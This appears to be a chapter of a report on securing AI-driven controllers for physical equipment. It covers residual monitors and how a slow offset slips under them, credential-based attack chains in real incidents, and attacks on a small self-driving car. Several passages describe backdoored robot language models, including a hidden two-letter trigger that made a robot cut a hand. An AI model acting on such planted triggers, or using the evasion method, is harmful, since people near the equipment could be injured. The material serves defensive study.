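Limits detect extreme values, but they miss a reading that is false and perfectly ordinary. Physics can help here. A monitor forecasts the next measurement from the last one and the command, then compares the forecast with what arrives. The difference is the residual, *r*. Small residuals are normal, so the monitor adds them up over time and subtracts an allowance, *b*, at each step:

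*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + |*r*(*t*)| − *b*)

It raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. This is a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) lists a variant that adds up positive and negative residuals separately.

The monitor would quickly detect a repeated reading of 24°C. The policy sets the fans to 50 per cent, so the forecast is 27°C, and the residual is 3 degrees every time. A constant offset is harder to detect. It causes a large residual when it first appears, but after that the false readings rise and fall as forecast.

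A careful attacker would introduce the offset gradually. Suppose the forecast is normally wrong by 0.2 degrees, and *b* is 0.3. The attacker lowers each of six successive readings by a further 0.5 degrees. Ignoring the normal error, each step adds 0.2 to *S*. On another day, someone props a door open and causes a single residual of 1.2 degrees, which raises *S* to 0.9.

| Alarm threshold | Gradual offset of −3 degrees | Open door |
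|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Alarm at the third reading, after 15 minutes | False alarm |
| 1.0 | Alarm at the sixth reading, after 30 minutes | No alarm |
| 1.5 | Missed | No alarm |

The middle threshold looks right for this attacker, but no threshold would catch one who moves the reading by 0.25 degrees at a time, because that stays below the allowance *b* and *S* never rises. Lowering *b* to 0.2 would catch some of these slower attacks, but *S* would no longer fall during normal operation, so a few open doors would eventually set off the alarm.

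Real attacks are also rare, so even a small false alarm rate creates a lot of work for little benefit. The hall takes 288 readings a day. If 1 per cent of them cause a false alarm, staff will deal with about three false alarms a day, or more than a thousand a year, perhaps without a single real attack in that time.

Detection methods balance false alarms against missed attacks differently, but they still have to trade one for the other. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) found that raising its detector's threshold reduced false alarms but increased missed attacks. Its method was more accurate than a CUSUM test designed to detect attacks as quickly as possible. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) tested two detectors, CUSUM and PASAD, on a simulated plant with different amounts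 of sensor noise. CUSUM needed a new allowance for each noise level, while PASAD needed only a new threshold and was more robust.

### Results on recorded attacks

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined five detectors on recordings from three industrial test facilities, SWaT, WADI and HAI. They set each detector's threshold so that only 1 per cent of the normal training data exceeded it. On later recordings from SWaT, a small water treatment plant, four of the detectors flagged 78 to 80 per cent of normal operation, while the fifth, GeCo, flagged 1.3 per cent.

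The plant's normal behaviour, as those four detectors measured it, had evidently changed since training. One response is to keep updating the definition of normal, but a long attack can then become part of it. Shi and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random moment of attack as more abnormal than a random normal moment; guessing at random would give 0.5. On SWaT, updating reduced GeCo's score from 0.887 to about 0.52, but on WADI, a water distribution system, updating raised another detector's score from 0.450 to 0.785.

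The average score over all 15 combinations of detector and recording was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with updates everywhere, and 0.809 with updates only where a screening test recommended them. The screening test used the complete recording, so a plant could not have applied it the same way during an attack.

Other detectors look for signs of an attack in software and network traffic instead of physical measurements. *Securing Swarms* (Boone and Afghah, 2025) reports 99 per cent accuracy for one such detector on network data from an industrial test system, but 88 per cent on data that also covered the operating system and ROS 2. A simpler method scored 95 per cent on the broader data, but its other results are what a program would get by giving nearly every sample the same label. The 95 per cent therefore probably reflects the mix of samples in the test, not an ability to detect attacks.

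These results support having someone investigate a detector's alarms, but not letting the detector shut equipment down by itself, at least not until it has run for months on that equipment with few false alarms.

### Handing over to people and conventional automation

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to ensure that every process involving AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set the thresholds for reverting in advance, such as a minimum level of safety or performance for the AI's output. They should also update their existing safety and emergency plans to cover the AI's possible failures and ways to bypass or replace it.

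For AI that directly controls equipment, the agencies recommend points where a person can intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes in the system's state. They warn that "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them" and that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. A manual fallback therefore needs regular practice.

The hall can follow most of this advice. It already has a conventional controller. With the fans at 50 per cent, the air takes a little over eight minutes to warm from 27 to 32°C, so an attentive operator has time to act as long as the screen shows the true temperature.

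Faster machines leave no such time. The F-16's instructor saw the danger and gave the right instruction three times, but an automatic system still had to save the aircraft. A four-legged robot corrects its balance every 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a person can't approve each correction. People can still approve slower decisions, such as the robot's destination, its maximum speed or a new policy, and let a device that is fast enough enforce them. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a robot's hardware interlocks respond, which would show whether they are fast enough.

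Reverting to conventional automation is also harder for some robots than for a cooling system. A robot that sorts unfamiliar objects from camera images may have no conventional program that can do the same job, in which case its only fallback is to stop. Stopping is easy for an arm bolted to a bench, but a four-legged robot halfway up a flight of stairs would fall if it lost power. It needs a second balance controller to bring it to a stable stance, and that controller needs working motors and at least some sensors the attacker has not reached.

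## Identity, and how separate weaknesses become a chain

An attacker's access to sensors and backup controllers depends largely on which accounts can log in to them. Suppose the server hall has one maintenance account that can install software, edit settings and send fan commands. An attacker who steals its password can load the older policy, add the calibration offset of −3 degrees or lower the fan cap, without finding a flaw in any firmware, message bus or model. If the account can also raise the cut-out's threshold, the attacker can remove the last barrier too.

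Signatures and message authentication would not stop this thief, because the older policy still has a valid signature and the message bus accepts the account's commands. Attestation would reveal the older policy, unless the thief can also edit the list of approved hashes.

### Stolen identities, excessive permissions and missing ownership checks

An attacker with a stolen identity passes authentication because the system cannot distinguish the attacker from the owner. In 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities. They used one to chase a dog around a Los Angeles home and another to shout racial slurs in El Paso. According to Deccan Herald, Ecovacs found no sign that anyone had taken passwords from its own systems and blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from one website on many others.

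An excessive permission lets a genuine account do more than its job requires, and causes no harm until someone misuses the account.

If a service never checks whether a device belongs to the user who is logged in, an attacker can log in with her own account and control someone else's device without stealing any credentials.

| Failure | Example in the hall | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
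| Stolen identity | A thief logs in as a technician | A second factor, such as a code from a separate device | Encrypting the connection |
| Excessive permission | An account for reading temperatures can also install firmware | Removing the permission | A stronger password, once a thief has it |
| Missing ownership check | A customer changes the fan limits in another customer's hall | Comparing the account with the device's owner at every request | A second factor, because the customer is who she says she is |

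The theft of about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 combined a stolen identity with a powerful permission. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) recounts the company's report. A fake recruiter persuaded an engineer to download malicious code onto a work computer. From there, and through an internal AI tool, the attackers compromised two more engineers. One had a token on his computer that let its holder deploy software. The attackers used it to deploy their own software and, according to Binance's preliminary findings, reached the service that signs its transactions.

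The attackers had already got into that engineer's previous computer in June. Binance had replaced it and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew his role and his colleagues' names. The attack moved money, but a token that deploys software to a robot fleet would be just as useful to a thief.

### Five dimensions of an attack chain

Feng and colleagues describe an attack chain by five dimensions:

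1. The entry point is where the attacker gets in.
2. The propagation path is the series of components through which the effect spreads.
3. The coupling interface is where one layer's output becomes something the next layer acts on, as when a downloaded file becomes the running policy.
4. The physical consequence is what the equipment does as a result.
5. Stealth or persistence covers how well the attack hides and how long its effects last.

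Three of the chains in their survey correspond to the firmware, the messages and the updates in the hall:

| Dimension | Firmware chain | Message chain | Update chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Firmware or a machine's controller | A communication channel | A trusted update server |
| Propagation path | Embedded software, then control, then motors | Messages, then the machine's record of its own state, then its task | Server, then firmware or policy, then local operation |
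| Coupling interface | The controller that turns instructions into movement | Programs that accept a message as current and correct | The step that turns a delivered file into trusted control software |
| Physical consequence | Overload, inaccurate movement or damage | Correctly formatted but unsafe actions | Unsafe behaviour that continues after the attack |
| Stealth or persistence | High-level software looks normal | Messages pass format checks | Good ordinary performance hides the change |

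The coupling interface is probably the most useful dimension for a defender, because a chain can break there. Feng and colleagues cite *From Prompt to Physical Action*, a study of hidden behaviour planted in a robot's language model. Planted output that matched the format of the robot's commands survived translation and moved the robot, but planted output in ordinary sentences did not reliably do so.

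Accidents can follow the same paths as attacks. A worn joint, a lost message or an incompatible software version can produce the same movement, so a check at the interface is useful against both.

The five dimensions do not include identity. In a hall with a single maintenance account, all three chains in the table share an entry point, even though they start in different places and an engineer could reasonably defend each one separately. Feng and colleagues recommend signed updates, authenticated messages and secure boot, among other defences, but someone who stole that account could pass many of these checks. The hardware interlocks they recommend would still limit the thief, as would applying their principle that permission to deliver a model update should not include permission to move the machine.

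### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers damaged equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked two heat-and-power plants and a manufacturing company. The damaged control equipment was conventional automation, with no learned controller. CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity response teams, described most of the campaign in its January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

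Each farm connects to the grid through a substation that usually has nobody on site. A small computer there, called a remote terminal unit (RTU), lets the grid operator monitor and control the connection. A combined firewall and remote-access device protected each substation's network. Its login page was open to the internet and did not require a second factor.

CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attackers first got in, because the attackers reset the firewalls and erased most of the evidence. Some of the firewalls had serious flaws in the past, in some cases for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have given access to many of them.

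Many of the networks were segmented, which should have confined an intruder to one part. But the firewall enforced the segmentation, and the attackers had administrator rights on it, so they could reach the equipment behind the firewall. Much of that equipment still had the passwords set at the factory or during installation.

| Equipment | Trust that failed | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
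| Hitachi RTUs | A default account could change firmware | Installed corrupted firmware, so the units restarted endlessly |
| Mikronika RTUs | A default password gave full control | Deleted the system's files |
| Protection relays, in two cases | A built-in account still had its default password | Deleted files the relays needed to run |
| Some operator computers | An administrator account had a default password | Ran a program that destroyed data |
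| Serial device servers, which connect older equipment to a network | A default password gave access to the settings | Reset them and made them unreachable, which slowed repairs |

A signature check could have made the Hitachi attack harder. Hitachi introduced one in firmware version 13.2.1, but owners had to switch it on. The affected farms ran four firmware versions, only one of which included the check, and none of the units running that version had it enabled. Even with the check enabled, an attacker could have bypassed it through a known flaw that was not fixed until version 13.7.7, which was newer than any version at the farms.

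The grid operators lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

Small differences in passwords limited the damage. Operator computers with a different administrator password survived, although the attackers tried to guess it. The attack also seems to have been partly automated. It worked through each network segment in address order and stopped at the first failure, so one well-configured device could protect those after it. A more careful attacker would have continued to the next address.

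### The two heat-and-power plants

The larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Attackers had been in its network for months, and the first signs of them date from March 2025, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the earlier and later activity came from the same group. Late in the year, attackers logged in through remote-access accounts that didn't require a second factor. They obtained privileged accounts and used the plant's own system for managing Windows computers to distribute a data-destroying program.

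Antivirus software missed the program, but another security tool detected it changing decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. This defence worked against an attacker with privileged accounts because it responded to what the program did, regardless of who had launched it.

The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Its investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* appeared in August 2026. The attackers reached the plant from a wind farm:

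1. Control of the wind farm's firewall let them reach a mobile router. Its installer had changed the default password, and CERT Polska could not determine how they got past the new one.
2. The router belonged to a private mobile network run by the grid operator, which allowed any connected device to contact any other.
3. An industrial controller at the heat-and-power plant was on the same network and still had its default password.
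4. That controller also had a connection to the plant's internal control network, where the attackers spent about a week exploring.
5. On 29 December they stopped several Siemens controllers and locked them with a password.

The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down at about 7 a.m. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs, so the outage was short and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The shutdown still interrupted generation at this plant, while the wind and solar farms kept generating throughout.

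Two sensible precautions failed to protect the plant. Its own firewall rejected the attackers' logins, but they had come in through the industrial controller. The grid operator required RTUs to communicate over a serial link, which helped protect the operator's network, but the operator had set no rules for the router's administration page. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack through a private mobile network, and found that the permissive configuration was common in Poland. It recommends blocking connections between devices on such networks and trusting an outside company's private network no more than the internet.

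In Feng and colleagues' terms, the coupling interface at many of the farms was the step where an RTU accepted new firmware. At the smaller plant it was the command that stopped the Siemens controllers. The attackers did little to hide the physical effects, but they destroyed the controller they had come through and reset the mobile router. Some of the router's records survived and helped CERT Polska reconstruct their route.

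The attackers disabled conventional controllers and did not redirect an AI. Firmware that fails to start is much easier to make than firmware that runs normally while misreporting measurements. The attack shows that they had permission to replace the firmware, but not that they could have written a subtle replacement. The only sign of AI was in the attackers' own tools, where CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of the data-destroying script used against the manufacturing company.

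### Vacuums that answered to a stranger

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the security token for his own device. Fortune (2026) reported that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

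*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Digitpatrox's repost of an article from The Verge, describes a demonstration by Azdoufal that a Verge journalist watched. His laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in nine minutes. He had access to more than 10,000 devices, counting portable power stations. Using only a serial number, he found a colleague's vacuum, saw which room it was cleaning and obtained a floor plan of the home.

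Azdoufal said he had also been able to steer other people's vacuums and view their cameras, and had tested this with a friend. DJI had blocked that access before the demonstration, so the journalist saw live video only from Azdoufal's own machine. None of the accounts describes a change to the vacuums' navigation software.

DJI said the connection had always been encrypted. DroneXL (2026) called this true but irrelevant, because encryption protects data on its way to the server but doesn't stop other customers whom the server lets in from reading it. The server needed to restrict each customer to messages from that customer's own devices, as SROS 2's permission files restrict access to topics.

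About half an hour before thousands of vacuums appeared in the demonstration, DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the issue. It later explained that its update of 8 February had not reached every server and that a second update on 10 February completed the repair. Azdoufal's program lost access by the next morning. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company fully resolved the issue and found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data.

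Azdoufal reported other flaws that were still unfixed, including one that let him view his own vacuum's video without its PIN. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, he later learned of a $30,000 reward, but DJI did not say which discovery it was for.

### Keys for someone else's robot

The G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by Unitree, had a similar failure that could have had more serious consequences. In August 2026 security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take complete control of the computer that moves it. One began over Bluetooth and needed the target robot's key. Unitree's cloud service would give that key to anyone with a valid account, without checking that the account holder owned the robot (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Laflamme then used a flaw in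 the robot's Wi-Fi set-up program to take control.

A compromised G1 could attack others within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, so the test does not show how far an attack would spread through a warehouse. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could replace the robot's onboard AI models or disable its collision detection. Either change could injure someone, since the robot weighs about 90 pounds, but Laflamme did not report making either one.

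Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026 and paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two reports. The check blocks the Bluetooth attack as he demonstrated it, but it doesn't stop someone who already has the robot's key. It also doesn't fix the other flaw, which an attacker can exploit over a network connection to the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected by the Bluetooth flaw. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm which version, if any, fixed either flaw.

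An earlier Unitree flaw shows the risk of robots sharing keys. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that two humanoid and two four-legged models contained the same encryption keys, which a researcher had published. Anyone with the keys could take control of any affected robot nearby. Unitree later said it had completed most of the fixes.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an attacker could also recover the key material that protected Unitree's updates and make an altered update that a robot would trust. The flaw appeared to affect every Unitree model on sale in February 2026. The attack chain still lacked a step, because there was no publicly known way to insert the altered file into the update process.

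### Do layers multiply protection?

A common argument for many layers of defence relies on multiplying their failure rates. Suppose the hall is protected by a login, an update check and a limit on fan settings, and each fails against one attacker in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail against one attacker in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose one attacker in five has a credential that opens all three. Those attackers always succeed, and the other four-fifths succeed one time in a thousand:

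0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.2008

The attackers now succeed about 20 per cent of the time, which is 200 times as often. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the arithmetic helps show which improvements are worth making.

| Arrangement | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 0.1% |
| One credential opens all three | 20.1% |
| The same, with each barrier ten times as reliable | 20.0% |
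| The same, with the credential stolen half as often | 10.1% |
| The credential opens only two of the barriers | 2.1% |
| Three separate credentials, each stolen independently by one attacker in five | 2.2% |

Making every barrier ten times as reliable barely reduces the attackers' success, because the credential still opens them all. Changing one barrier so that the credential no longer opens it reduces their success by nearly nine-tenths. The last row assumes that stealing one credential does not help attackers get the others. If an engineer keeps all three credentials on the same laptop, the figure returns to about 20 per cent.

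The Polish attack is hard to explain if the barriers were independent. If the chance of getting into each site were one in a thousand, an attacker would have to try about 30,000 sites to get into 30. Default passwords and similar remote-access arrangements are a much better explanation. The firewall was one of the barriers, but administrator rights on it gave the attacker a way through the others.

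Layers still helped where the attackers' credentials did not cover them. The security tool at the larger heat-and-power plant stopped a program launched with privileged access, and a different password protected some operator computers. Multiplying failure rates is reasonable for barriers like these only after checking what one stolen account, one administrator or one faulty product could open.

### Separating authority over the model, settings and limits

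The most direct remedy is to divide the maintenance account's powers. In the hall, the division could look like this:

| Authority | Who holds it | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with its scaling bounds | Two developers, who must both sign | Fan limits and the cut-out |
| Everyday settings | Site technicians, within fixed ranges | The model, the fan limits and the ranges themselves |
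| Limits | A safety engineer, using a physical key on site | The model and everyday settings |
| Fan commands | The policy's server, using a key that expires | All of the above |

A thief with a technician's password could then make only small changes to everyday settings and could not lower the fan cap. A thief with both developers' keys could install a bad policy, but the cut-out would still act at 32°C.

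This division can fail if one administrator can create accounts, reset passwords and change permissions for everybody. CERT Polska notes that even if no account had covered all the network segments, the attackers could have used their rights on the firewall to give themselves that access. At least one authority should therefore be outside the account system, which is the main advantage of a physical key for the cut-out.

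If each device has its own key, a stolen key opens only one machine. Per-device keys would have prevented one published set of keys from opening four models of Unitree robot. But separate keys are not enough, because DJI's servers accepted one Romo vacuum's token for thousands of others, and Unitree's service gave out G1 robots' keys to strangers. The service also has to check ownership whenever someone requests a key, reads data or sends a command. A robot's ownership record must change when its owner sells it, or the previous owner will keep control.

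A stolen credential is less useful if it expires soon. If the G1's key had expired every day, the July repair would have locked out earlier thieves within a day. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant explored its network for a week before they acted, so they would have had to renew an expiring credential many times. As with the hall's expiring message keys, short lifetimes help much less while the attacker still controls the machine that receives each new credential.

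Two-person approval prevents an attacker with one stolen account from making a dangerous change, if the two people's accounts are really separate. The Binance attackers eventually controlled three engineers' accounts, so requiring approval from any two of them would not have stopped the theft. The second person should use a separate device and be able to see exactly what the change will do. Requiring approval for every adjustment would encourage people to accept requests without reading them, so it makes sense to reserve it for new models, wider limits and new administrator accounts.

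Divided authority also slows emergency repairs, which may help explain why installers leave default passwords on equipment at unmanned substations. A sealed emergency credential is a reasonable compromise if using it raises an alarm and staff replace it afterwards. It should let staff restore conventional control but not install a new policy.

### Has anyone completed a chain against a learned controller?

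No public report up to early December 2026 appears to describe a complete attack of this kind on a deployed learned controller. Such a case would need an attacker who got in through firmware, updates, settings, messages or credentials, and evidence that this changed what a working learned controller did to real equipment. The nearest cases each lack at least one part:

| Case | Attack or test | What happened | What is missing |
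|---|---|---|---|
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Attack | Controllers stopped, and a turbine shut down | A learned controller |
| Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | Attack | Intruders took over robots in homes | Evidence that a learned policy's decisions changed |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Accidental discovery, then demonstration | One token gave access to thousands of vacuums | A malicious attacker and a changed policy |
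| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Research test | Full control of the computer that moves the robot | A changed model, and a victim outside the test |

A robot that cut a plastic hand made the news in October 2026. According to Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, researchers at Binghamton University planted a hidden trigger in the language model that planned the robot's tasks. Adding two letters to a request to cut an apple made the robot cut the hand instead. This is further from a real attack through the layers around a model than the headlines suggest, because the researchers altered the model itself, without having to compromise those layers, and the robot was in their own experiment.

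The experiments in earlier sections show that individual steps work, including installing unauthorised firmware, delivering false measurements and making a robot with a learned policy move dangerously. In the Polish attack, real attackers passed from one organisation to another and stopped equipment. This evidence makes a complete chain plausible, but it is little help in estimating how often one succeeds, since an attacker who gets through one step may fail at the next.

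The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Disabling a conventional device is often an easier way to cause damage, which may partly explain the lack, but victims may also fail to recognise an attack. Staff at the smaller Polish plant first blamed a maintenance contractor and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. An operator whose learned controller lets a room get too warm might similarly blame the model and retrain it, leaving an altered calibration in place.

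## Whether ordinary security practice is enough for AI controllers

The real attacks described so far exploited weaknesses that have little to do with machine learning, such as default passwords, open login pages and missing signature checks. Some people therefore argue that AI controllers need only the protections that industrial equipment should have had all along. Others argue that a trained policy creates problems that those protections do not address. The answer affects how an operator divides its budget between the model and the system around it, and both views appear in official guidance and European law.

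### The case for ordinary practice

To change what the hall's fans do, an attacker has to alter firmware, an update, a setting, a message or somebody's permissions. Engineers have protected all of these for decades, and the protections work the same way whether the controller is a neural network or a formula. A signature check, for example, can be used on any type of file.

CISA and its partner agencies take this view in part of their December 2025 guidance. That part tells operators of operational technology (OT) to "integrate AI systems the same as any new OT systems". This means testing whether the AI system affects safety, for example by causing delays, and putting any new remote connection through the existing approval process.

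CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published in April with four other US government bodies, doesn't mention AI at all. Zero trust is an approach to security that assumes an intruder is already inside the network, so no user or device gets access merely by being connected to it. Several of the recommendations would protect the hall:

- Staff need a second login factor to change firmware or control logic on critical systems.
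- Each value inside a controller has its own read and write permissions, so an account that reads temperatures cannot lower the fan cap.
- Safety systems are separate from control systems.
- Engineers compare backup files with the code that is actually running, which would reveal the older policy.

Limited budgets are another reason to take this view. The attackers in Poland accomplished a lot using default passwords, and a plant that still has them will improve its security more by changing them than by studying its neural network.

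However, many operators have not applied these controls. According to CISA, most industrial networks run without authentication or encryption, and equipment can stay in service for decades. This is a reason to apply the established controls, but it doesn't show that AI needs different ones.

### The case that learned controllers add something

In *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), a sponsored article in The Robot Report, the security company VicOne argues that ordinary practice is not enough for robots. Conventional safety assessments, it says, check whether a machine stays safe when something fails, but an attacker can make a robot behave dangerously while its camera, model and controller all appear to work. VicOne sells tools that test for this, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

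Some of its evidence supports the view that ordinary security practice is enough. Its examples of attacks on the system around the model include encryption keys built into robots and messages that need no authentication, which are familiar faults with known fixes. Its more distinctive examples involve the model itself. In one study, an ordinary object like a coffee mug triggered planted behaviour 97 per cent of the time.

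European lawmakers also treat AI as different. The July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act lists unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack among the risks inherent to AI systems. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners advises treating AI like other equipment, but it also lists AI-specific risks. The two positions are compatible, because AI controllers could need all the usual security measures and some additional ones.

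Whether they need others depends on four claims about how learned controllers differ from conventional ones.

A neural network has no written specification to compare its behaviour with. An engineer can check the straight-line policy by hand, but not Zhan and colleagues' much larger network. If that network opens a valve to 40 per cent, engineers have no document showing that 60 would have been right. This makes it harder to use specification-based detection, a method CISA recommends, in which engineers define the range of valid behaviour and a monitor flags anything outside it.

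However, an engineer can compare the logged outputs with those of a trusted copy. Engineers can also specify outcomes, such as a maximum air temperature, without specifying every valve position. Conventional equipment often lacks a complete specification too. Han and colleagues, for example, found unstable parameter combinations within ArduPilot's documented ranges. With a learned controller, the main difficulty is that engineers have no easy way to judge whether an approved policy's action was sensible. This matters most after an incident, when someone has to decide whether the policy or its inputs caused it.

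Conventional machines also keep behaviour in settings, including the gain that Quarta and colleagues changed on their robot arm. This weakens another claim, that AI controllers keep more of their behaviour in data and instructions, such as scaling bounds, prompts and chat templates.

The difference is clearer for written instructions. A schema can reject a fan cap of 50 per cent, but nobody can define a permitted range for a sentence. The changes to Grok's instructions at xAI, for example, would have passed any check of type or length. The claim is therefore strong for controllers built on language models and fairly weak for the hall, where all the settings are numbers.

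Developers also replace learned policies more often than conventional control programs, perhaps every few months in a system like Zhan and colleagues'. CISA recommends that engineers, safety specialists, operators and maintenance staff review every change to an industrial system, with a full backup before and after. It acknowledges that this process is almost always slower than updating office computers. Yet in their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend continuously updating models with new data. An operator who follows both recommendations has to repeat the review for each retrained network, and will be tempted to exempt models from it.

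Replacing the policy often also makes intruders harder to detect. Industrial systems change so little that unusual activity stands out, which CISA counts as an advantage. A detector trained on normal activity under the old policy may need retraining under the new one. An operator can avoid this by keeping the same policy for years, if it accepts some loss of efficiency. But frequent releases may help security, because a team that signs, tests and reverses releases every month gets more practice than one that does so every five years.

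Finally, a policy may act on a false input without any obvious fault, as happened with the calibration offset in the hall. But that policy was linear, and the same offset would also cause errors in an ordinary thermostat.

A trained policy adds an innocent explanation for a controller's errors. CISA and its partners warn that models can drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from their training data, and that their decisions can be hard to explain when something goes wrong. Staff who expect drift may retrain the network when they should have checked the probe. This is a plausible guess about how people behave, not a measured effect.

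These differences make an attack harder to notice and diagnose once it has begun, but they don't give an attacker a new way into the hall. They are a reason to supplement ordinary practice with checks such as a trusted copy of the model and an independent thermometer, but not to replace it.

### Attacks on a small self-driving platform

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on perception, commands and timing against the same learned controller. They used two small research vehicles, a Waveshare JetRacer with an Nvidia Jetson Nano computer and a Yahboom ROSMaster X3 with a faster Jetson Orin NX. The main measurements all come from the Yahboom.

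The vehicle's only sensor for this task was a camera that took 30 images a second. Software kept the bottom half of each image, shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels and passed it to ResNet-18. The researchers had retrained this standard image-recognition network to predict a target point on the road. A simple formula turned the point's horizontal position into a steering command. The vehicle drove at 1 to 2 metres per second on a marked track under controlled lighting.

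The attacker was already inside the vehicle's software, knew the network's weights and could alter images, commands and timing. The experiment therefore measured the damage after a break-in, not the likelihood of one. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack, and the researchers made ten runs for each attack:

- Two attacks changed the camera image's pixels in whatever way would most mislead the network. One, known as FGSM, did so in a single step, and the other, PGD, in ten smaller steps.
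- Two others added random noise to the image or replaced it with a synthetic picture of a road.
- One changed the steering command after the network had computed it.
- Two disrupted timing, by delaying images or discarding them.
- One used a projector to cast false lane markings onto the real road, which required no access to the software.

In the table below, steering deviation is the average difference from normal steering, on the vehicle's own scale, with the standard deviation across runs.

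| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 ± 0.01 | – | – |
| Changed steering command | 0.72 ± 0.71 | +2% | −0.3% |
| Ten-step pixel attack (PGD) | 0.42 ± 0.16 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Synthetic image | 0.34 ± 0.07 | +9% | −1% |
| Projected lane markings | 0.27 ± 0.13 | −7% | +4% |
| One-step pixel attack (FGSM) | 0.27 ± 0.11 | +24% | −21% |
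| Random noise | 0.20 ± 0.05 | +8% | −1% |
| Discarded images | 0.08 ± 0.06 | +25% | −75% |
| Delayed images | 0.07 ± 0.03 | +1,317% | −75% |

Changing the steering command had the largest average effect, barely changed the timing and required no knowledge of the network. But the effect varied greatly between runs, and it was the only one of the eight steering results that Nguyen and colleagues did not mark as statistically significant. Its size also depended partly on the false commands the researchers chose to write. The result shows that this attack bypasses the model, but not that it is generally stronger than the others.

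The pixel attacks were rather crude, as they could change each pixel by up to about 57 of its 255 brightness levels. PGD started from random noise within that limit, and its ten steps could move a pixel by only a tenth of the limit in total, so the noise may have caused much of the effect. PGD also made each image take about 35 times as long to process because it ran on the vehicle's own computer. An attacker who prepared the changes in advance might avoid that delay.

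The timing attacks removed three-quarters of the images but hardly affected the steering, probably because the vehicle was so slow. At 7.5 images a second, it moved only 13 to 27 centimetres between images, whereas a car on a motorway at 30 metres per second would move 4 metres. The reported figure for the processing time of delayed images is unreliable. Its confidence interval runs from −1,104 to 3,738 per cent, although the researchers marked the result as highly significant.

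### Hardening the model or securing the system

Developers can harden a network by including misleading images in its training. This might have reduced the effect of the pixel attacks, but it cannot help when an attacker changes the steering command after the network produces it or discards images before they reach the network. Securing the vehicle's software would help against seven of the eight attacks, including the pixel attacks, because all seven required access to that software. The eighth, which used a projector, would still work, and the remedy is a more robust model or a second type of sensor.

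The experiment therefore supports securing the system first, though the seven-to-one ratio reflects which attacks the researchers chose to test and does not predict how attacks on real roads would divide. Some attacks on perception can also be carried out physically, without breaking into the system. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a patch on the road surface made a lane-keeping system leave its lane.

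They suggest that a monitor could identify an attack from its combined effect on steering, processing time and image rate, but they did not test this or any other defence. A monitor that watched only the timing would probably detect PGD and the missing images. It would be worse at detecting changed commands, synthetic images and projections, because these left the timing close to normal. Comparing the network's output with the command that reaches the motors would reveal the changed commands, just as a log revealed the lowered fan cap in the hall.

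Large changes to the steering command triggered the vehicle's own limits in only 1.8 per cent of trials. This figure must come from a larger set of trials than the ten runs in the main results.

Larger vehicles could respond differently. Many combine cameras with radar or laser sensors and track objects over time, so a brief error may have no effect. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which attacks that caused over 70 per cent of detections to fail could still leave a complete driving system's behaviour unchanged. Their own experiment measured steering, not whether the vehicle left its lane or hit anything, so it is good evidence of where attacks can act on a learned controller but much weaker evidence of how dangerous each attack would be in a car.

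### What the rules require, and of whom

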